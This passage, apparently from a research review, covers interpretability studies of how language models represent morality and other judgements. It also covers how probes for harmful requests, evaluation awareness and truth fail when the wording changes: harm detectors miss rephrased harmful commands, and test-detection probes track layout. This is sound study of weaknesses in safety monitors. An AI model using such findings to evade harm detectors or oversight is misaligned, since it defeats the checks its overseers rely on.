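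They report that the models distinguish the moral foundations in a way that agrees with human judgements. This structure already exists in models trained only to predict text, and later training changes parts of it. Reddit posts vary far more in grammar than the scenarios do, so this result is better evidence that the representations don't depend on form than any set of matched pairs. The evidence is still indirect, because posts about care probably contain more words like "hurt" and "suffering", and a direction that responded mainly to such words could also separate the posts.

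Yu and colleagues looked for more specific components by selecting the sparse autoencoder features closest to each foundation's direction. They ran 50,000 web documents through the models, collected the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and had GPT-5.1 describe them. The descriptions were clearly related to particular foundations. But each passage was centred on the single token with the highest activation, so some of these features may respond to particular words rather than to ideas.

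They also steered the models by adding a direction to the last token's hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the added vector. Steering with either the directions or the selected features shifted the models' moral answers predictably, so the directions can influence behaviour as well as being readable. But these shifts don't show that a direction contains only morality, because a vector that mixes harm with emotional vocabulary, or one that works only for statements, could also change the answers.

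Yu and colleagues overstate how well the separate directions support the view that morality has several dimensions and can't be reduced to harm. Researchers who supply labels can find directions for many categories, including ones the model makes little use of. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group moral texts by their hidden states without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The best agreement score was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

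Reblitz-Richardson also found no sign of the predicted split between protecting individuals and holding groups together, but the result could not have reached the usual 5% significance threshold even if the theory were exactly right, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three.

### Moral content and grammatical errors

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, varied grammar and morality independently. They wrote 17 first-person sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. Each had four versions, with from zero to four or more grammatical errors, for 68 sentences in total. For example, "I stole medication from an elderly patient in my care" became "I stealed medication" in one version and "I steals many medications" in another.

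One group of native English speakers rated the morality of the actions and another rated the grammar of the sentences, both on a scale from −10 to 10. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = .05), so people could judge the grammar without being influenced by the act, and vice versa.

The researchers gave language models the same two tasks. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical ratings had a correlation of .46. It gave a score of −3.77 to the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, which people had rated 8.22. The influence went in one direction only:

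| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Moral ratings and human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .56 | .06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .72 | .45 | .06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .80 | .40 | .06 |
| Qwen3 32B | .95 | .04 | .05 |
| GPT-5.4 | .96 | .07 | .04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .98 | .06 | .04 |

Moral content affected the grammar ratings of the first three models, but grammatical errors did not affect any model's moral ratings. The slight correlation between the human ratings would account for the values of .04 to .06 in the last column.

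Cho and colleagues' full results suggest that the effect has more to do with a model's generation than with whether the model is open or closed. They describe the effect as absent from closed models, but GPT-3.5, an old closed model, shows it most strongly, and Qwen3 32B, an open model, doesn't show it at all.

The correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was still .40 with sentences that were equally predictable at every level of error, so it is less likely to arise just because sentences about wrongdoing are harder to predict. Unpleasantness is also a less likely explanation, because it had a weaker effect on its own. When Cho and colleagues used morally neutral scenes, such as a hot bath or a dead rat, the average correlation with the grammar ratings was .18, compared with .37 for moral content in the same models.

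The effect extends beyond grammar. In a second set of sentences, the researchers placed cheap or expensive objects near the same 17 actions and asked what the objects were worth. In Qwen2.5 7B, the answers correlated at .73 with the model's moral ratings but only .30 with the logarithm of the actual price. Moral disapproval seems to lower the model's ratings of other things.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the rating removed the grammar effect in all 11 models that had shown it. The models therefore had the information needed to separate the two judgements, but failed to do so when they answered immediately.

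### The same asymmetry in the hidden states

Cho and colleagues built two directions in the models' hidden states: a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences. They then projected the 68 test sentences onto both. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets of projections had a correlation of .75. A sentence's moral content strongly affected its projection onto the grammar direction, but grammatical errors had no detectable effect on its projection onto the moral direction.

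The moral projections were not completely independent of errors. In layer 9, errors shifted them while moral content had no detectable effect, which suggests that the direction didn't yet measure morality there. From layer 15 onwards, moral content had a much larger effect than errors, but errors still caused small, detectable shifts in several later layers, including all of the last seven. The ratings were therefore more independent of errors than the hidden states were.

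The two directions also overlapped in the version of the model trained only to predict text. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model might represent the value of deeds, sentences and objects similarly because people use the word "good" for all three.

They then intervened on the moral direction while the model answered. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect on moral ratings, so they subtracted twice the usual amount:

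x − 2(x·v/|v|²)v

Doubling the subtraction reverses the component along v instead of removing it. In the earlier example, with "She was cruel" at (5, 5) and v = (3, 4), ablation left (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting twice as much gives (−3.4, −6.2), and x·v changes from 35 to −35.

When Cho and colleagues applied this to the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to human ones. The correlation between its estimates of economic value and actual prices rose from .20 to .55. Its ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. They conclude that moral information normally interferes with the model's grammatical and economic judgements.

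The improvement in the grammar ratings more likely comes from partly cancelling the model's moral information than from fully reversing it. The model may hold this information along several directions, so that reversing one partly cancels the rest. If a grammar rating were the true grammatical quality plus a fixed share of the moral value, fully reversing the moral part would make good deeds lower the rating by as much as they had raised it. Since grammar and morality are almost uncorrelated in these sentences, the ratings would then match human ones no better than before. Partial cancellation also fits the moral ratings, whose correlation with human ratings on a separate set of scenarios fell from .92 to .68 but did not turn negative. Flipping a random direction would have been a useful further control.

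### Errors are not a change of category

The asymmetry supports the view that models encode moral content by meaning. The moral ratings from nearly all the models correlated with human ratings at .97 or higher, even though most of the sentences contained errors such as broken agreement, missing articles and wrong tenses. These errors should have disturbed the ratings if the models recognised wrongdoing from the form of a sentence.

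But the errors left most of the important words in place. "I steals many medications from elderly patients" still contains "steal", "medication" and "elderly patients", so a model that only added up the associations of words would pass the same test. A few of the most damaged versions even gained a word that hints at guilt, such as "secretly" or "evilly". Other changes to the same sentence would be more demanding:

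| Change | Example | Has the moral judgement changed? | What a model that only added up words would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | I steals medications from elderly patient | No | Give the right answer |
| Grammatical category | My theft of medication from an elderly patient | No | Succeed only if "theft" resembles "steal" |
| Voice | Medication was stolen from an elderly patient by me | No | Give the right answer |
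| Roles | An elderly patient stole medication from me | Yes, the patient is now to blame | Miss the change |

Handling an error is also a different task from handling a change of grammatical category. To handle "stealed", a model only has to recognise a damaged form of a familiar verb, and internet text contains many such mistakes. "Theft" is correct English but a different word, with a different starting vector and a different place in the sentence. Every test sentence began with "I" followed by something the speaker did, so no model had to find the act inside a noun or work out who was responsible. Rewriting the 17 actions in correct English as noun phrases, passives and sentences with reversed roles would test both abilities with the same rating scales and directions.

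## Interventions that separate moral content from the word "morally"

A component of a language model can change the model's answer to a moral question without responding to moral content. Given "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", a model favours a next word like "wrong". An attention head that shifts this answer might respond to the harm done to the child, to bad conduct of any kind, or only to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues designed prompts to distinguish these explanations and ran them on 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

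### Pairs for five standards

They used a language model to draft 282 pairs of short phrases. The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens, and one version is better than the other by a particular standard:

| Standard | Better version | Change in the worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking | 80 |
| Prudential (self-interest) | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting | 37 |
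| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking | 24 |
| Epistemic (evidence) | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | severe drought | 40 |

The 107 pairs about self-interest, manners, taste and evidence are the main comparison set, because they also judge what someone does. Liga and colleagues call them normative pairs.

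Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing their intended categories. They chose the better version in each pair, said whether the pair judged anyone's conduct, and rated how much the difference between the versions concerned each of the five standards. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four annotators agreed with its intended better version and class (moral, normative or descriptive). That left 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative ones, so the annotators saw the intended contrast.

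Every phrase appears in the same two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Two short sentences come first, one calling a sunny day good and one a flat tire bad, because models rarely continue a bare "is" with an evaluative word.

The explanations predict different results. Heads that respond to moral content should matter more for moral pairs than for normative ones, while heads that respond to conduct in general should matter equally for both. Heads that respond to the word "morally" should lose their influence when the prompt ends in "is".

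### How one pair becomes a share

The score for a prompt is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The difference between the two versions' scores measures the model's preference for the better one.

Suppose the score is 0.5 for "Comforting a crying child" and −0.3 for "Mocking a crying child", a gap of 0.8. If patching one head's output from the "Comforting" run into the "Mocking" run raises the score from −0.3 to −0.1, that head's effect on this pair is 0.2. The researchers repeat this for every head, one at a time, and convert each effect into a share:

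share of a head = |its effect| / sum of |effects| over all heads

Here is the calculation for an invented model with four heads:

| Head | Effect, moral pair | Share | Effect, etiquette pair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 | 50% |
| B | 0.06 | 15% | 0.03 | 15% |
| C | −0.02 | 5% | −0.01 | 5% |
| D | 0.12 | 30% | 0.06 | 30% |

If A and B are the heads under test, their combined share is 65% on both pairs. The ratio of moral to normative share is therefore 1, which means these heads are not specific to moral content. Head C also has a share, even though it pushes the model toward the wrong answer, because shares measure the relative size of a head's effect and ignore its direction.

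### Three ways to mistake a component for a moral one

Every head in the table has twice as large an effect on the moral pair, so comparing raw effects would label all four heads "moral". Liga and colleagues had this problem in an earlier search that compared 73 moral pairs with 32 control pairs about things like the weather. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on the moral pairs. But the average effect over all heads was 2.25 times as large on those pairs, so most of the 442 were not unusual. When shares were compared instead of raw effects, only 20 to 107 heads per model passed the significance test.

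Another error comes from control prompts with a different ending. In the same search, the moral and normative prompts ended in "is morally", while most neutral ones ended in "is typically". Far more sparse autoencoder features separated moral prompts from neutral ones than from normative ones, by a factor of 4 to 18. It would be natural to conclude that most of these features represent judgements of conduct in general. To check, the researchers swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activation of 91 such features:

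| Phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Replacing "morally" at the end of a moral prompt reduced the features' activation by a factor of about 20, while changing the prompt's content but keeping the word reduced it by only about a third. The features had looked normative because the normative prompts also contained "morally".

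The remaining error is to test components on the examples used to select them. If 1,000 people each flip a fair coin ten times, about 11 of them will get nine or more heads, but those 11 will average only about five heads in their next ten flips. A search through thousands of features likewise selects some that did well by luck. In one of the earlier analyses, the selected features seemed to favour moral content by factors of about 18 and 20. Accounting for selection reduced these factors to 1.9 and 1.5.

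New pairs only partly solve this, because any two sets of phrases differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in standard. Heads chosen on moral pairs may therefore do slightly better on other moral pairs even if they don't respond to morality. As a mirror-image control, Liga and colleagues chose heads on normative pairs and checked how strongly those heads favoured other normative pairs.

### One circuit for several kinds of judgement

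The main test used the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in the earlier search. On the 227 new pairs, they showed no meaningful preference for moral content. With "morally" in the prompt, their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on normative pairs (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided in advance to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference.

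When the prompt ended in "is", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads, so they were not responding only to the word "morally". The results are consistent with these heads helping to judge conduct by any standard.

The evidence is stronger for the 14 models together than for each one. Individual ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 with the word "morally" and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it. Only eight models with the word and five without it had intervals entirely between 0.8 and 1.25. No model showed a strong moral preference, but several estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest one.

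To test whether a different choice of heads could be more specific to moral content, the researchers also selected ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, while heads chosen on normative pairs favoured normative ones by 1.01. Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. The heads chosen on moral pairs therefore had no special advantage in either prompt.

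Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but not that the model depends on that head. To test dependence, the researchers replaced the outputs of the ten heads with their averages over all prompts. In the prompts with "morally", this removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs, while replacing random sets of ten heads removed about 1% on average. In 10 of the 14 models, the effect was larger than for any of the 20 random sets. In two of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, replacing some of the random sets also removed the entire preference, so their results provide little evidence about these particular heads.

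Liga and colleagues describe the ten heads as part of an evaluation circuit, a group of connected components that the model uses for good-or-bad judgements. At the last token, the heads give 28% of their attention to "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head. They also attend more than average to the words that distinguish the two versions, and these proportions are almost the same for moral and normative pairs. Very little of their output affects the answer directly, so they must influence it mainly through later components.

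The word "morally" delays the point at which the last token's hidden state first carries half of the preference, from about halfway through the network to about two thirds of the way through. The timing is nearly the same for moral and normative pairs.

The same heads could pass on different information for the two kinds of pair, but other evidence suggests that the information overlaps a good deal. The researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states of the acceptable and unacceptable versions, once for moral pairs and once for normative pairs. Late in the network, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding a combined direction moved moral, normative and descriptive judgements the same way in all 14 models. A shared signal like this could help explain why some models in Cho and colleagues' experiments gave lower grammar ratings to sentences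 about wrongdoing.

The circuit is less clearly involved when the model doesn't have to produce an evaluative word. In one test, the model saw both versions of a phrase as options and had to continue "I choose Option" with "A" or "B". Removing the ten heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but it reduced it more than removing any of the random sets did in only 6 of the 14 models.

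### Information about the kind of standard

The models can still distinguish moral matters from matters of manners. They were given five examples and then phrases to complete that ended in "is a matter of". Among words for the five standards, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the model's next word from a middle layer by treating the remaining layers as a linear function. In prompts ending in "is", the lens's probabilities for moral words distinguished moral pairs from normative ones almost perfectly at the best layer (AUC 0.95 to 0.99).

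They then removed the direction that the lens associates with moral words, or changed it in related ways. The preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 8% in most of these models and by about 10% in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B. In seven of the eight models, the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all. The models therefore use the information only slightly.

A linear classifier could also identify the standard, with a median accuracy of 83%, from the output of the ten evaluation heads. It did equally well on ten random heads. The information is spread widely through the network, so we learn almost nothing about a head's function by finding it in that head's output.

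Moral pairs also differ from normative ones in topic, which could help such a classifier. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 35 "twins" that describe the same situation but differ in which standard applies. For example, "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, while forgetting your own seatbelt is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the original pairs gave the moral twin the higher moral score about 90% of the time. A broad difference in topic can't explain this result, but detecting mentions of other people could, because moral twins often contain them and so do many of the moral pairs used for training.

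The twins did more to change how individual neurons are interpreted. In four Llama models, disabling a few hundred neurons chosen for responding differently to moral pairs had reduced the moral preference by 5% to 9%, with almost no effect on normative pairs. But in Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the same neurons reduced the preference by 5.9% on moral twins and 5.4% on their prudential counterparts. The neurons seem to respond mostly to the kind of situation, such as a car journey without a seatbelt, rather than to who would be harmed.

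### Features that follow the word

The sparse autoencoder features behaved very differently from the heads. Liga and colleagues used 14 autoencoders, trained on seven of the models, to test the features that had separated moral from neutral prompts in the earlier search. On the new pairs, descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" produced 70% to 99% as much activation as moral phrases with the same ending. Even a phrase about a harvest activated the features if it ended in "morally".

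They also tried other endings. The table gives the median activation on moral phrases for the ten autoencoders that read from layer 7 or later:

| Prompt | Activation relative to "is morally" |
|---|---|
| … is ethically | 79% |
| … is socially | 50% |
| … is logically | 31% |
| Morally speaking, … is | 18% |
| … is | 16% |

Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the prompt had almost no effect, so the features mainly respond to the word at the position where the researchers read them. Being an adverb can't be the main reason a word activates the features, at least in Llama-3.2-1B, because "typically" is an adverb and barely activated them. The features may still partly detect adverbs, since "morally", "ethically", "socially" and "logically" are all adverbs.

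The models still preferred the better versions of moral pairs without the word "morally". Their median gap fell from 1.00 to 0.71, while feature activation fell to 16%. A verdict can therefore depend on what a phrase means while a feature labelled "moral" mostly tracks a word. A monitor relying on that feature would miss moral content in prompts without the word.

A smaller set of features, chosen because they separated moral from normative prompts with the same ending, did respond more strongly to moral content. In 11 of the 14 autoencoders, descriptive phrases activated these features only 9% to 40% as much as moral ones. However, removing them had almost no measurable effect on the models' preferences. The researchers then searched the new pairs for similar features and tested those features on pairs not used to select them. Without "morally" in the prompt, removing these features reduced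 the moral preference by 5% to 10% in 4 of 10 autoencoders, and the normative preference by less.

This result helps reconcile the study with that of Yu and colleagues, who chose features by comparing moral wrongs with breaches of social convention. Adding those features to the hidden state usually shifted moral questionnaire answers at least as much, per unit of steering, as adding the whole moral direction. A feature can change answers when added but have little effect when removed, because removing it tests whether the model normally relies on it.

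The autoencoders also have a serious limitation. Let d be the difference between the hidden states of the two versions of a pair, and d̂ the difference between the autoencoder's approximations of them. Liga and colleagues measured how much of d the autoencoder captures:

R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

A perfect approximation scores 1. An autoencoder that gave both versions the same approximation would score 0, because d̂ would be zero. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders averaged below 0, so they represented the change from "Comforting" to "Mocking" worse than if they had ignored it. The models may well represent moral content in parts of the hidden state that these features miss.

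In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with features for reasoning. They selected features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or short phrases into the ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. Those figures include small increases and use whichever insertion method worked best for each feature. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase.

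For 248 of the remaining features, they had a language model look for texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to familiar openings such as "Let's break down". The test is demanding, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, but it shows that these features depend heavily on wording.

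Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. In a simplified version with perpendicular features, the training penalty on active features shrinks every value by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the amount is 1, a repeated word contributes 3 to a single feature, and the meaning of the text contributes 1 to each of nine features. The two contributions are equally large overall (3² = 9 × 1²), but after the penalty the word's feature is still 2, while all nine features for meaning are zero.

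The calculation assumes that the meaning varies from text to text with no common direction. If descriptions of wrongdoing do share a direction, as the probe studies suggest, a feature could capture it as easily as it captures a word. The argument explains why features for words are likely to appear, but it doesn't rule out features for meaning. Ma and colleagues add that a model could spread its reasoning over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

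### Actions, things and full sentences

The moral and normative pairs use the same four sentence patterns. This controls for grammar in the main comparison, but it also means the comparison cannot measure grammar's effect. Some of the other tests vary grammatical form.

The best evidence that the evaluation circuit works across grammatical forms comes from a test on ETHICS, a public collection of short scenarios that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The circuit's ten heads were identified using phrases like "Comforting a crying child", which have an "-ing" verb and no stated agent. The ETHICS scenarios are complete first-person sentences, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Liga and colleagues tested 400 of them in three prompts. Removing the ten heads reduced the score difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by a median of 37% to 39%, compared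 with 1% to 3% for random heads.

The models therefore rely on the same heads for full sentences as for "-ing" phrases. In the prompt with "morally", they could still tell right from wrong nearly as well as before, with the median AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.86. The 37% to 39% drop therefore reflects scores that moved closer together while their order stayed mostly the same. All the ETHICS scenarios have moral content, so this test can't show whether the heads respond more strongly to moral content than to other content in full sentences.

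The descriptive pairs hint that form may matter. All 40 are noun phrases about a thing, such as "The taste of ripe strawberries", and the evaluation heads' share of the effect was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on these. To find out why, the researchers wrote pairs such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and the same phrase with "Losing". These describe something good or bad happening to a person, with no conduct to judge. When prompts ended in "is", the heads' share on the new pairs was the same as on normative pairs and 1.22 times their share on the noun phrases. When prompts ended in "morally", their share on the new pairs was about halfway between their shares on the other two groups.

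Liga and colleagues conclude that at least half of the original difference is between phrases about a person and phrases about a thing. However, the new pairs also use the "-ing" patterns of the normative pairs, so the difference could equally be between verb phrases and noun phrases. The experiment shows that the heads distinguish the phrases even when there is no conduct to judge, but separating the effect of the person from that of the grammar would require noun phrases about people, such as "A win in the village raffle".

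The moral pairs have the same gap. "Mocking a crying child" acts partly like a noun, because the whole phrase is the subject of the sentence, and partly like a verb, because "mocking" takes an object. Liga and colleagues did not compare it with "The mockery of a crying child" or "They mocked a crying child". All their prompts were in English, and even the instruction-tuned models were given plain text to complete rather than a question in their usual chat format. The results may not carry over to larger models or to longer answers in conversation.

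## Probes for truth and for harmful requests when the wording changes

Few researchers have tested moral probes on reworded sentences, but many have tested probes for two related properties this way: whether a statement is true and whether a request is harmful. These probes often fail when the wording changes. This may be because the model no longer represents the property in a way a probe can read, or because the probe learned something else from its training examples, such as a typical phrasing.

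Researchers can apply the old probe to the new wording (a transfer test) or train a new probe on it (a retraining test). Only a failed retraining test is evidence about the model itself.

### A perfect probe that learned the wrong thing

Suppose each of a model's hidden states contains only two numbers. The first represents grammatical form, with 3 for questions and −3 for commands. The second represents harm, with 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. This model represents harm the same way in questions and commands.

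A researcher trains a probe on harmful questions, at (3, 1), and harmless commands, at (−3, −1). The difference of means is (6, 2). To score a request, the probe multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and flags anything above 0:

| Request | Hidden state | Score with (6, 2) | Score with (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless command | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
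| Harmful command | (−3, 1) | −16 | 2 |
| Harmless question | (3, −1) | 16 | −2 |

The probe classifies all its training data correctly, but it misses every harmful command and flags every harmless question. Training on all four kinds of request fixes this. The harmful requests then average (0, 1) and the harmless ones (0, −1), so the direction is (0, 2), which classifies every case correctly.

Retraining would also have shown that the failure came from the original probe, not the model. A new probe trained only on commands gets the direction (0, 2) and separates harmful commands from harmless ones. If the model had put both kinds of command at the same point, such as (−3, 0), the new probe would have failed too.

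Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found almost the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes in this case were supposed to detect whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and user messages, but benchmark questions also have a fixed layout, such as multiple choice. Devbunova therefore had another model rewrite user messages in benchmark layouts. For tests without such a layout, she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

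| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in a benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe clearly responded to layout. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user messages. Tone can't either, because the probe almost never classified user messages as tests when they were rewritten in a formal academic style.

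The balanced probe's success is less convincing. The first line of a dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so a score of 100% suggests that the probe detected which dataset the line came from. All the user messages, rewritten or not, came from one collection, and the test prompts came from others. The probe was also trained on examples of all four kinds. With thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually sort four tight clusters into any two groups, even if the clusters in each group have nothing in common. Balanced data removes the known confound, but only a test on data from a new source can show that the probe doesn't rely on another one.

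### Detectors for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran transfer tests on probes for harmful requests in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on harmless prompts from a collection called Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested it on three new collections, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench). These are the ranges of accuracy across the seven models:

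| Harmful training prompts | New prompts from the training datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts that the probe flagged. The Gemma 3 27B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of the HarmBench prompts.

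Wang and colleagues did not count the questions and commands in their datasets, but the training data seem to have the same flaw as the invented example. They describe Alpaca as instruction-following data, and most of its prompts are commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, as its name suggests, and so does most of BeaverTailsEval. The harmful test prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench are mainly commands, and the probe with direction (6, 2) misses harmful commands.

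Mood can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many ordinary questions, and a probe that responded only to questions would have flagged them. The real probes accepted 79% to 95% of Dolly, so they must also have used other differences between the datasets, such as topic or vocabulary.

Still, the Dolly results look less reassuring beside the others, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. For example, the Gemma 3 27B probe that flagged no HarmBench prompts flagged about 10% of the Dolly prompts. A tendency to flag questions would produce this reversal, but an overly strict threshold alone would not.

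Wang and colleagues then looked for the cues behind the high scores. They trained and tested a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, on the same datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so the harmful and harmless collections are easy to distinguish by surface features alone. This doesn't prove that the probes used those features, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

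In a more direct experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace dangerous words with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. This corresponds to the harmless question in the invented example, which scores 16 because of its form.

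The replacements could have left some traces of the original vocabulary, because GPT-4o was told to use words that sounded or looked similar and was given the example of "lauder clothes" for "launder money". But so many false alarms would be hard to explain if the probes had mainly detected harm.

When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on the phrasing of the instructions. In the transfer tests, however, such probes tended to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless even when they were harmful, so they could have classified the paraphrases as harmless just because the wording was unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have tested this, since a probe that detects harm should still flag the paraphrased versions.

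The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to the vocabulary, but the example also begins with "How to", as many harmful requests do, so both cues may have contributed.

### Harm that the failed probes missed

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every collection tested, including HarmBench and AdvBench. They conclude that the weakness lies in the probes rather than in the models' understanding.

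That comparison is not quite fair, because the probes read the hidden state after the request alone, whereas the direct question tells the model to make a judgement. The model might work out whether a request is harmful only when the prompt asks it to.

A later study suggests that much of the information is present either way. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained linear probes on a range of safety datasets and tested each on a dataset left out of its training. For Llama-3.1-8B without an added question, the AUC on HarmBench was about 0.81, meaning that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one about four times out of five. Wang and colleagues' probes on the instruction-tuned version of that model had flagged only 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench. AUC and accuracy measure different things, but the contrast makes it unlikely that information about harm was missing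 from the hidden states.

David and Fomin also added a short instruction after the user's message for the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The AUC on HarmBench rose to about 0.91. Across nine datasets with harmful prompts, the average gain in Llama was 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, or 3.6 points when the only labels in the instruction were a meaningless "A" and "B". Asking for a classification therefore seems to make harm easier for the probes to detect, even without any mention of harm in the instruction. The effect was small in Qwen, where the probes already did well, and in Gemma even an irrelevant sentence helped a little.

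PCA, a method that plots hidden states along the directions in which they vary most, can miss such information. Wang and colleagues found that harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites formed overlapping clusters in these plots, and took this as further evidence that structure dominates. In the invented example, form varies three times as much as harm, so a plot along the main direction would separate questions from commands and show almost nothing about harm, even though the model represents harm perfectly.

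### Truth and the word "not"

Truth probes are a better-understood case of failed transfer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that small neural networks could distinguish true from false statements using a language model's hidden states. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B and negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun", for example, to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

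| Probe's training data | Test statements | Accuracy, scientific facts | Accuracy, companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed statements on other topics | Affirmed | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Affirmed statements on other topics | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| All affirmed statements, plus negated ones on another topic | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might detect a property such as "true and contains no negation", which matches truth perfectly when every training statement is affirmed. Such a probe would classify all negated statements as false and score about 50%, since about half of them are false. The 37% to 41% accuracy on scientific facts is below that, which suggests that the probes partly ignored the "not". A probe that ignored it completely would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the affirmed one.

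An unsupervised method had an even plainer problem with grammar. Contrast-Consistent Search, developed by Burns and colleagues, learns from pairs of opposite statements without being told which one is true. It gives the affirmed statement a probability p⁺ and the negated one a probability p⁻, and tries to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that tracked truth would make both terms small, but so would a probe that used no information about truth and gave 1 to every affirmed statement and 0 to every negated one.

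In the last layer of LLaMA 30B, Levinstein and Herrmann's probe mostly distinguished affirmed statements from negated ones. Its average output was 0.97 for affirmed statements and 0.04 for negated ones, but it was only 55% accurate at telling true statements from false ones. They had normalised the two groups of hidden states separately to hide the grammatical difference, but the probe still detected it.

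### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failure on negated statements in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One is a general truth direction, along which true statements lie on the same side of false ones whether they are affirmed or negated. The other is sensitive to this polarity, so true affirmed statements and true negated statements lie on opposite sides.

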